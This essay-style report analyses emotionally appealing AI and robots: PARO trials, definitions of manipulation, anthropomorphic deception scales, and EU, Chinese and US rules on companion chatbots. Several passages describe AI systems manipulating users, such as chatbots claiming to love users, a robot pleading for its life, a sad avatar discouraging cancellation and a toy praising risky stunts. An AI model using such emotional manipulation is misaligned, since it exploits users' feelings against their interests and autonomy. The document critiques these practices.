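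In a lawsuit against Character.AI, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Millions of viewers already knew the character's face and history, which may have made it easier to love than a new one. But her complaint was mainly about what the chatbot wrote and how the company had designed it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what had caused the boy's death.

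### Pictures of suffering

Scammers can exploit people's sympathy with a still image, without any conversation. After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, the BBC reported on fraudulent appeals, including a Twitter account that repeatedly posted an AI-generated image of a firefighter holding a small child among collapsed buildings. The firefighter had six fingers on one hand. The account's posts included requests for donations in cryptocurrency.

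The child's face was presumably meant to make people feel protective, and it came with a request for money. This is closer to the full chain than most commercial products are, because a donor to a fake appeal loses money and the fraudster gains it. But the earthquake was real, and people who had watched the news already wanted to help. Fraudsters also used genuine photographs in their appeals, and without a comparison between the two kinds of appeal, we can't tell how much the generated child added. It may only have saved the fraudster from having to find a picture that nobody would recognise.

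Sometimes the gain is attention. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, an AI-generated image of a crying girl in a boat holding a puppy spread widely on social media. Many people shared it to criticize the US government's response. Amy Kremer, a Republican official, left her post up after others told her the picture was fake, and wrote that its origin didn't matter because it represented what people were going through.

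Her reaction suggests that labels have limits, since she knew the girl didn't exist and still thought the picture was worth sharing. Politics probably influenced her as much as the puppy did. Someone who already believed that the government had abandoned the victims could see the image as an illustration of that belief without needing it as proof.

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Some pages sent their audience to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist. Some images drew attention through pity, such as those of sad children, but the pages also did well with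 attractive kitchens, log cabins and pictures of Jesus.

### A baby seal in the care home

PARO, a robot made to look like a baby harp seal, uses many of the same cues to help people. It has white fur and large dark eyes, moves its head and flippers when someone strokes it, and makes seal-like noises. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, chose a seal partly because few people have handled one, so most can't compare the robot unfavourably with the real animal. Care homes use it mainly to calm and comfort people with dementia.

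*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative trial. The researchers randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 participating residents who had dementia, to one of three groups. In the first group, residents spent 15 minutes alone with the robotic seal PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with a PARO that looked and felt the same but did not respond, because its robotic functions were switched off. The third group received their usual care.

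In video recordings, residents with a working PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care. They also talked to the robot and looked at it more than a third group did with a switched-off PARO, which served as a soft toy. The working robot did no better than the soft toy in other respects, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft and appealing to hold, which a care home could buy for far less.

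A smaller study, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, compared PARO sessions offered once a week with sessions offered three times a week, over a month, among 85 participants in six facilities. The caregiver burden score fell by 3.3 points with three sessions a week (plausible range 0.3 to 6.3). Residents' symptoms also appeared to improve, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial had no group without PARO, and if the facilities were split evenly, each group had only three, so one unusually good home could have affected the result.

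There are also many studies, most of them small. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of assistive devices, lists seven PARO studies with significant effects on well-being, including two that found less loneliness and three that found better or more stable quality of life. The list gives little idea of how large the benefits are. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* gives observer bias as one reason to doubt earlier results. Such bias is hard to avoid because a nurse watching a resident cuddle a robot seal knows which treatment the resident is getting.

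PARO prompts affection for something that can't return it, and some of the people who hold it may believe that it is alive. But it is meant to benefit the person holding it, and the trials measured whether that person was better off. Most companion apps lack such evidence. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week programme in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation, so it may help least with the residents whom staff find hardest to calm.

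## When does an appealing design become manipulation?

PARO and the pleading robot use many of the same cues, yet most people would think better of the seal. Explaining why requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Three designs help to show where they differ:

- a robot vacuum cleaner with two large eyes on its lid, which its owner bought partly because it made her smile
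- a sad-eyed avatar that looks up at a subscriber from the cancellation screen
- a robotic seal in the arms of a care-home resident who has dementia

### Rival definitions

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulation changes a person's decision without their noticing, or in a way they couldn't easily notice. Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives to weigh, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening.

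Their example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who put martinis in front of him are tempting him, and he can see that they are. Friends who post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will see them and worry about his weight, are manipulating him, even though he would agree with their aim. On this view, an obvious guilt trip isn't manipulation. It is coercion if the person can't resist it, and otherwise the person has acted for a bad reason.

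Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this definition is hard to apply. A strict reading covers only influences that never enter a person's deliberation, which is how people imagine subliminal adverts work, so it excludes even nagging. A loose reading covers every non-rational influence, including dressing well for a job interview.

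Robert Noggle's 1996 account is easier to use. He held that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as trying to influence someone by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition doesn't require the manipulator to profit, but exploitation involves a gain at someone's expense. The last column of this table therefore adds that condition.

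| Design | Hidden influence | Any non-rational influence | Unsuitable emotion | Playing on a weakness for gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner with eyes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sad-eyed avatar | Not if its purpose is obvious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotic seal | Yes, if the resident thinks it is alive | Yes | Yes, if she thinks it is alive | Not if it is there for her benefit |

If manipulation means bypassing reason in the loose sense, all three designs count as manipulative. That definition isn't much use, because it covers both a pair of painted eyes and a sales trick without distinguishing between them.

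The hidden-influence view gives the strangest results. It may not count the avatar as manipulative, because a subscriber can see the sad face and guess why it is there, although most people would call that a guilt trip and consider guilt trips manipulative. It does count the seal as manipulative when a resident believes it is alive, because she can't see how it is influencing her. Susser and colleagues could reply that manipulation is sometimes justified. They accept that it may be right to manipulate a kidnapper, for instance, but they think doing so still causes harm, which has to be weighed against the benefit.

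They would judge the avatar differently if the company had tested fifty faces and shown this subscriber the one that worked best on people like her. She would probably assume that everyone sees the same face, and Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it undermines assumptions that are usually reliable. They also think manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's own vulnerabilities. So on their view, how the company chose the face matters more than how sad it looks.

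Anne Barnhill's version of Noggle's account gives less reason to call the seal manipulative. She adds that the faulty belief or emotion is typically not in the person's own interest, and a resident who feels calmer has lost little. Under the condition about gain, the seal is also not manipulative as long as the home bought it for the resident's sake. A home that bought seals so it could employ fewer carers would be harder to defend.

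The definitions also disagree about intention. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation has to be intentional, which is a problem if nobody wrote the plea and it came from an automated comparison or a round of training. They partly solve this by also criticising "manipulative practices", which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Michael Klenk argues that carelessness is enough. On his account, a manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows people a good reason to do what he wants. A company that keeps whichever face sells best without asking why fits this description.

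Barnhill has also suggested that, for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. With appealing machines, the complaint is usually that the owner couldn't have known why the face looks as it does, that the face made her feel something that didn't suit the situation, or that it left her worse off.

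### Can cuteness be a dark pattern?

The vacuum cleaner does well in the table partly because the example leaves out its camera. The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming* described a generation of companion robots that recognise the faces and voices of family and friends and connect to the internet and other devices in the home. Lacey and Caudwell of Victoria University of Wellington argued in it that cuteness makes such robots seem vulnerable and in need of protection, which makes people forget how much personal data the robots can access.

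The 2019 paper "Cuteness as a 'Dark Pattern' in Home Robots" gives three reasons why cuteness may be a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into doing something they didn't intend. Cuteness encourages people to use a robot before they have thought about it. The robot's large eyes can hide cameras, and its apparent helplessness gives owners a false sense of control.

The point about cameras is the easiest to check, since anyone can find out where a robot's camera is. The Kata robot's camera is in its nose, but its eyes can still mislead, because an owner who wanted some privacy might cover them and forget the nose.

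The argument about control fits Zebrowitz's research, in which people saw adults with babyish faces as harmless and weak. In Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robots, similarly objects to any technology in the home, cute or not, because "someone else designed and controls it". An owner can put her robot in a cupboard, but she can't decide what its next software update will do.

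The idea that cuteness stops people from thinking has less support. Infant faces attract attention quickly, but in Nittono's experiments pictures of baby animals made people more careful, and a larger study found no effect. A direct test would give people the same robot with either a cute face or a plain one, and count how many looked at the privacy settings before switching it on.

Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024), in *When it's Cute but also Dark*, extended the argument to the online farming game *FarmVille 3*. They found cuteness throughout the game and connected it to the commercial interests behind the game. Because they analysed the game's design and not its players' behaviour, they can't show that the animals' big eyes led anyone to spend more or give away more.

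Cute robots may harm animals as well as users. In *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots*, Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025) compared the baby-schema features of dog-like robots with those of real dog breeds, and they want designers to put animals' wellbeing first. If a popular robot puppy made people keener on dogs with flat faces and bulging eyes, for instance, real dogs could suffer.

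Suppose Lacey and Caudwell are right that the vacuum cleaner's eyes keep its owner from thinking about its camera. If the maker intended this effect, Susser and colleagues could count the eyes as a hidden influence even though she sees them every day, because she would assume they were there to amuse her. Susser and colleagues make the same point about the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce them in the hope that people would drink instead.

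### Honest and dishonest faces

Some legal scholars and roboticists would judge a robot by whether its humanlike features mislead people. *Block that metaphor* (2018) traces the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" to *Averting Robot Eyes*, a law review article by Margot Kaminski, Matthew Rueben, Bill Smart and Cindy Grimm. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which sets out the main types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. They wanted this classification to help designers protect privacy while a household robot is still being designed.

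When people close their eyes, for example, they stop seeing, and anyone nearby can rely on that. A robot could close its eyes and keep filming, which would make its eyelids a dishonest signal. The Kata robot's eyelids give an honest signal because they droop when its battery runs low. This test is easier to apply than most definitions of manipulation because an inspector only has to compare what the face suggests with what the machine is doing, without knowing the maker's motives.

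It is harder to apply to the sad-eyed avatar. Its face suggests a sadness that it presumably doesn't have, but few subscribers would believe it is sad, so the false expression may deceive hardly anyone.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, count false expressions as deception too. They use a common distinction between hiding what is true and showing what is false, and they grade machines by the human qualities they claim to have:

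- Level 0 (no deception): the machine claims no human qualities, though its owner may still give it a name.
- Level 1 (transparent): it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine.
- Level 2 (implicit): it talks as if it had aims of its own and doesn't correct people who believe this.
- Level 3 (explicit): it claims to have feelings, beliefs or a lasting self.

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0. If it said "I love to vacuum!" it would move to Level 3, and if it then added that it was joking and couldn't love anything, it would drop to Level 1. Babel and colleagues put the companion app Replika at Level 3 because its chatbots claim to love and miss their users.

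They think Level 1 should be standard for most products. Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping children learn. Level 3 is acceptable only in rare emergencies, for example when a person is suicidal and the machine says "I will miss you if you die". At every level, they want users or their guardians to consent in a proper conversation about the risks, rather than by accepting a long user agreement.

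One of their examples, an earlier experiment, shows why a company might be tempted to move up the scale. A Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It influenced them much more when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. But people had nothing to lose by pleasing it, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would give up to do so.

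The scale also measures what a machine claims, which can be quite different from what it does to people. A silent vacuum cleaner at Level 0 could send a plan of the house to its maker. The seal seems to enjoy being stroked, which arguably puts it at Level 3, although no one's life depends on it. Babel and colleagues allow that a therapeutic companion might need Level 2 to work at all. They call the framework a preliminary draft and say researchers still need to find out which levels people consider acceptable for which uses.

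### Three defences of appealing machines

Bhat and Long (2025) argue in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* that people can know they are dealing with a machine and still feel understood. They cite a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Horstmann's participants also knew that the Nao was a robot, and some of them still left it on. These findings count against the most common defence of appealing designs, which is that users know the system is a machine.

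Such feelings aren't always a problem. People cry at films without thinking that the actors are dying, and they don't consider the director dishonest. Bhat and Long are more concerned about what the feelings lead to, such as trusting a chatbot's advice too much or coming to depend on it.

Bhat and Long may see deception too readily, however. They audited six chatbots, with one researcher holding ten conversations on each, and they criticise the way replies appear gradually, as if someone were typing. They consider this technically unnecessary and say it suggests that the system is thinking. But language models produce text piece by piece, and showing the words as they arrive saves the user a wait. Bhat and Long accept that their audit doesn't show what any of the features they examined cause users to believe.

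What users know matters most if manipulation has to be hidden, because people who understand an influence can take it into account. The subscriber can't do that just by knowing that the avatar is a machine. She would also need to know why it looks sad now, and whether the company chose that expression because it had worked on her before.

Another defence is that people choose cute things and enjoy them. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, complain that research on humanlike AI concentrates too much on its risks, and they point to benefits in education, therapy and medical consultations. Like Phillips and de Visser, they see humanlike cues as adjustable. They want designers to match the cues to what the system can do, rather than make it as humanlike as possible, because a face that suggests abilities the system lacks leads to disappointment.

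This is a good defence of the vacuum cleaner, because its owner saw the eyes in the shop and liked them. The defence is weaker for the avatar, because a subscriber who chose a cheerful character when she signed up didn't choose to see it look miserable when she tried to leave two years later.

A company that chooses an avatar's expression to stop people leaving is responsible for that choice, even though the avatar has to have some expression and any face will affect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument in defence of nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

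The encyclopedia also gives the defenders some support by citing Michael Phillips, who reviewed a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. The influence of faces also seems limited, since a trustworthy face made much less difference to investors who could see how a partner had behaved before. But a weak influence can still be manipulative, even if it does less damage.

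The best defence is that affection can benefit the person who feels it. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" may get someone out for a run she wanted to take anyway. Philosophers discuss a more serious case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The friend seems to be supporting her own choice, but many would still say he should have used a more honest method if he had one.

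That condition matters for PARO, the robot seal. In Moyle's trial, a switched-off PARO, in effect a soft toy, did as well as a working one in some respects, and it is less likely to convince a resident that it is alive. Where a soft toy comforts residents just as well, a care home has both a moral and a financial reason to choose it.

An owner can lose more than money when affection works against her. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, another 2019 paper, Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy, their ability to make decisions they recognise as their own. A subscriber who got her money back might still be upset to learn how the company had kept her subscribed. That suggests asking, as a rough test of any of these designs, whether the owner would still be content after learning how it works on her and why. The vacuum cleaner's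 owner probably wouldn't mind. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, in which case her family has to judge for her.

### Feelings that fit the machine

The case against the avatar depends on the assumption that it can't suffer, which would make pity for it a mistake. Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI can be sentient, but they also call a machine's claim to selfhood a lie. These views are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows whether a system feels anything, its maker can't know that "I'm sad" is false, only that there is no good evidence for it.

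In 2025, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed an "emotional alignment design policy", under which an AI system should prompt feelings that fit its actual capacities and its moral status (how much its interests count), if it has any. A design can fail by prompting too much concern, as when a subscriber keeps paying to spare an avatar that feels nothing, or too little, as would happen if a company put a system that could suffer in a plain grey box that nobody would hesitate to switch off.

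Taken literally, the policy seems to count against PARO, the therapy seal. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most patients who interacted with PARO treated it as if it were alive. But people can treat a thing as alive without believing that it is. A child who tucks in a teddy bear may know that it can't get cold, and some of the people who talk to PARO may also know that it isn't alive.

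*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more basic objection that designers can't match feelings to a system's moral status unless someone can work out what that status is. Schwitzgebel's second policy is for developers to build, as far as possible, only systems that are clearly not conscious or systems that clearly deserve moral consideration. This would partly avoid the difficulty, but he doesn't claim that it is always feasible, and he expects some AI systems to remain doubtful cases.

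For those cases, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends avoiding designs that encourage people to infer consciousness from humanlike behaviour or from what the system says about itself. This is sensible for products on sale now, because a company can add a sad face to almost any of them. But the rule reduces the risk of too much concern for AI systems by accepting a greater risk of too little, since it would help to conceal a system's feelings if one ever had them.

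Appearance affects these judgements even though it is poor evidence of feeling. In a 2024 experiment by Ali Ladak and colleagues, participants read descriptions of AI systems and judged how wrong it would be to harm them. The researchers used a conjoint design, randomly varying several features of the descriptions at once to work out how much each one changed people's answers. The features with the largest effects included a humanlike body and signs of good social behaviour, such as expressing emotion, recognising it in others and cooperating.

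A manufacturer can supply most of these features without giving a machine any capacity to suffer, but a system that could suffer might have no body and be impolite. People who judged by such features would make both of the errors Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe, one with each machine. Ladak's participants only read about the systems, and seeing a face or hearing a voice might affect them more strongly. It is also easier to call harming a machine wrong than to give something up for it.

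Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman mainly worries that people will become too concerned for AI. In an August 2025 essay, he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people would believe it was conscious and start to campaign for AI rights. He wanted companies to build AI that is useful to people without presenting itself as a person. Two months later, Microsoft gave Copilot an animated face called Mico, a smiling coloured blob. This doesn't strictly contradict his warning, since Mico doesn't claim to be conscious, but it shows how hard it is to distinguish a friendly design from a seemingly conscious one.

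Critics objected to Suleyman treating concern for AI welfare as part of the problem. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, replied that people can worry about more than one thing at a time. Researchers can investigate whether any AI system has feelings while also trying to protect users who become too attached to one that doesn't. Suleyman's rule would make that investigation harder, because a system trained never to mention feelings would give the same answers whether or not it had any, as would a system trained to sound lonely.

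Suleyman and his critics could still both object to the avatar on the cancellation screen. If it feels nothing, the company is keeping people paying out of pity they have no reason to feel, and if it did feel something, the company would be using its unhappiness to sell subscriptions.

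## Which laws and safeguards apply, and do they work?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to judge each case on its own facts. Two of the bans might cover the avatar that looks up sadly from the cancellation screen.

The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these are true:

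- An AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban applies even if an AI system uses no manipulative technique. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, as the disability-services network EPR explains. The system must again distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

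### Proving a case against the avatar

If a designer drew one sad face that is shown to everybody, it's doubtful that an AI system did anything. The case against the company is stronger if a model picks the face for each subscriber. Because she can see the face, it isn't subliminal, so an authority would have to argue that it is manipulative or deceptive. The company isn't excused just because nobody planned the effect. The European Commission accepts in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training.

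It is harder to prove that the face changed a decision. Suppose that out of 100 subscribers who reach the cancellation screen, 20 stay if the face is neutral and 25 stay if it is sad. If the sad face drove nobody away, it kept five people. A large enough A/B test could show this convincingly, but nobody could tell which of the 25 they were, so a subscriber who stayed and blamed the face would have a one-in-five chance of being right. Article 5 also covers effects on groups, which helps an authority, but the company holds the test records.

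The harm must also be significant. If the subscription costs €10 a month, each of the five loses €120 over a year, and few people would call that significant. If a million subscribers saw the same screen, the company would collect €6 million. An authority might argue that this total is significant, since the ban on manipulative techniques refers to harm to groups. The company would reply that the Act's preamble protects common and legitimate commercial practices, and that asking customers to stay is one of them. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, but that is true only when the harm is serious enough.

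The guidelines' examples involve much worse harm than an unwanted monthly fee. In one, a companion app uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make people attached to it, leading to addiction-like behaviour and possibly suicide. In another, an AI toy praises children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture. Affection plays a part in both, but an authority that relied on these examples would still have to explain why the fee belongs in the same category.

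The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie", because of his age or the effects of his stroke. It probably wouldn't protect a healthy 40-year-old who is lonely after a divorce, although she may be just as reluctant to leave a chatbot. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions.

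### A switch for adults, a design duty for children

The Commission has since proposed two laws that come much closer to addressing this kind of exploitation. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

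Some emotional selling is already illegal. The 2005 directive's blacklist includes explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy. That wording doesn't cover a robot's plea for its own life, which isn't about the trader's livelihood, or a sad face, which isn't an explicit statement. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry that list over and add to it.

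According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal would ban ten dark patterns outright, including presenting cancellation as the wrong choice and repeatedly asking people to reconsider. An authority wouldn't need to show that an avatar had changed anyone's decision or done them much harm, which would remove the worst problems of proof under the AI Act. It would only have to persuade a court that an avatar's miserable expression presents cancelling as the wrong choice. That interpretation seems fair, although the drafters were probably thinking of buttons and wording.

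If that failed, the authority could try the general rule in Article 10, which covers any online interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also describes a wider test of vulnerability than the AI Act's. It includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might cover the woman after her divorce.

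Article 17 deals with emotional design more directly. If a company intends its product to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would, adults must be able to switch off features such as autoplay, rewards for daily use and simulated personal relationships. Key4biz's *Compagni AI* notes that the proposal's introductory clauses name AI companions and general chatbots, and that the authorities responsible for the AI Act would enforce this article for AI systems.

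The proposal doesn't define excessive use, but National Law Review suggests that a company's own data may settle the matter. A firm that tested and refined a feature to increase the time people spend would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the effect. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that under Article 34, a court or regulator could demand evidence of how a practice works and how it affects consumers. That evidence might include the results of a company's tests of different sad faces, and a refusal to provide it could count against the business.

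Critics think a switch is not enough. Key4biz points out that it protects only people who know it exists, find it, and choose to use it, even though the system is designed to keep them engaged. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called the choice of an opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Turning the features off by default, as Key4biz proposes, would answer much of this criticism and still let people who enjoy a companion's affection turn them on. Companies won't like that default, because it would make a new owner's first meeting with the robot rather dull.

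Children would get stronger protection under the other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. In *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, Zarkos (2026) explains that makers of AI companions and general chatbots would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships and are likely to create emotional dependency. The chatbots couldn't normally reuse what a child had told them earlier, and makers would have to test for risks before launch. The rule wouldn't forbid a humanlike character or an affectionate tone as such.

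Roeingh (2026) asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A company could run a trial like the four-week ChatGPT one on its own product, find no effect on dependence, and present that as proof of compliance, even if dependence would take a year to develop.

Both proposals also leave it unclear whether they cover pet robots. A furry bear that coos when stroked encourages attachment, but a court might not call this an "interpersonal" relationship. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence.

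### Companion laws in China and the United States

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in effect since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 regulated emotional design more extensively than any Western law then in force, though the final rules may differ considerably from it. Scannell (2026), in *China's Draft Framework For Emotionally Interactive AI*, reports that the draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, audio or video. A face or a voice could therefore break the draft rules even if the words were harmless. The draft banned "emotional manipulation" and "emotional traps" that induce unreasonable decisions, and it barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

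It also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The risk is that a company that can tell which users are most attached, and so whom to protect, can also tell who would be most likely to give in to a plea.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and they must tell users they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

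California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to give notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a suicide-prevention procedure. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also provide a reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Users harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to limit unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that clause.

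Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law restricts how sad a chatbot may look or sound. Both also cover only systems that converse. SB 243 applies to those with a "natural language interface", and New York's law to those that keep up a personal dialogue. Casio's Moflin only wriggles and coos, so neither law would cover it, however attached its owner became.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach faces and voices? | Whom does it cover? |
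|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Yes, if they help cause significant harm | Everyone, with a separate ban for some vulnerable people |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Yes, as part of an interface or simulated relationship | Consumers; the Article 17 switch is for adults |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Yes, if they simulate a relationship likely to create dependency | Minors |
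| China's rules | In force | Yes in the draft | Everyone |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Only sexually explicit images shown to minors | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors |
| New York's companion law | In force | No | Everyone |

Other legislators are moving towards rules on design, mostly for children. Whitford (2026) reported in July on a bill from two Democrats in the US House of Representatives that would make chatbot developers disable harmful features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, the UK government plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s, and not only on companion apps. That breadth makes sense because the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and ordinary chatbots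 that people use for companionship.

Toys may eventually face broader checks, because toy-safety law covers the whole object. From August 2030, a new EU regulation will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. In principle, an assessor could then object to a bear that looks heartbroken at bedtime, but that will be too late for children who get one this Christmas. In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the California state senator who wrote SB 243, proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. The ban would be easy to enforce, but it would also block any good toys that companies might have made in those years.

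### What developers promise

The largest AI developers have written their own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to discourage replies that might contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That month it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI said a new version of its model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in this area by about 80%, and it would test future models for the problem before release.

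In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks its Claude models to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest.

These rules are more specific than most of the laws, but the companies judge their own compliance, and the rules mainly cover what a model writes. A firm that puts the model inside a plush toy decides how the toy looks, including its eyes. A developer can cut off such a firm's access to the model, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear, but only after outside testers had published their results.

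### Does it help to say "this is an AI"?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard in these laws, and there is decent evidence that it can weaken affection. Tobias Kleinert and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 492 people discussed personal questions by text. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only when they believed the AI was human. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had sent them.

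Labels seem to do less against persuasion. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far opinions moved. A reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas much of the comfort in a kind message comes from believing that somebody cared enough to send it.

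But the experiments on affection compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who thought they were talking to a human. A robot's owner is unlike the second group because she already knows that it is a machine, as did the people who gave in to the Nao's plea, so she learns nothing new from a notice.

The notices are also poorly timed. A manipulative goodbye takes effect within a minute or two, so a reminder every three hours is unlikely to appear at that moment, and one at the start of the day will be forgotten by then. A notice on the cancellation screen would at least appear in time. It might be more useful if it explained that the company chose the AI's expression because fewer people cancel when they see it, but I know of no company that would disclose this voluntarily.

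Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in 2026 that such reminders could distress isolated users, some of whom confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human. Although this is an argument rather than an experimental result, it is a reason to test reminders on these users before making them more frequent. Compliance is easy to check, since anyone can open the app and see whether the reminders appear.

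### Plainer designs and quieter goodbyes

If knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't help people much, a company could make the chatbot less affectionate. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026), in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared two versions of a chatbot's written replies. In one version the chatbot was warm and personal, and in the other it was more open about being a machine. Adolescents rated the warm version higher for humanlikeness, emotional closeness and trust.

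So a plainer style reduces attachment, at least at first. But the adolescents who preferred the warm version tended to have worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety. They may be the most likely to become dependent, and they may also have the fewest other people to talk to. The experiment can't show which matters more, because it measured only immediate reactions to written replies.

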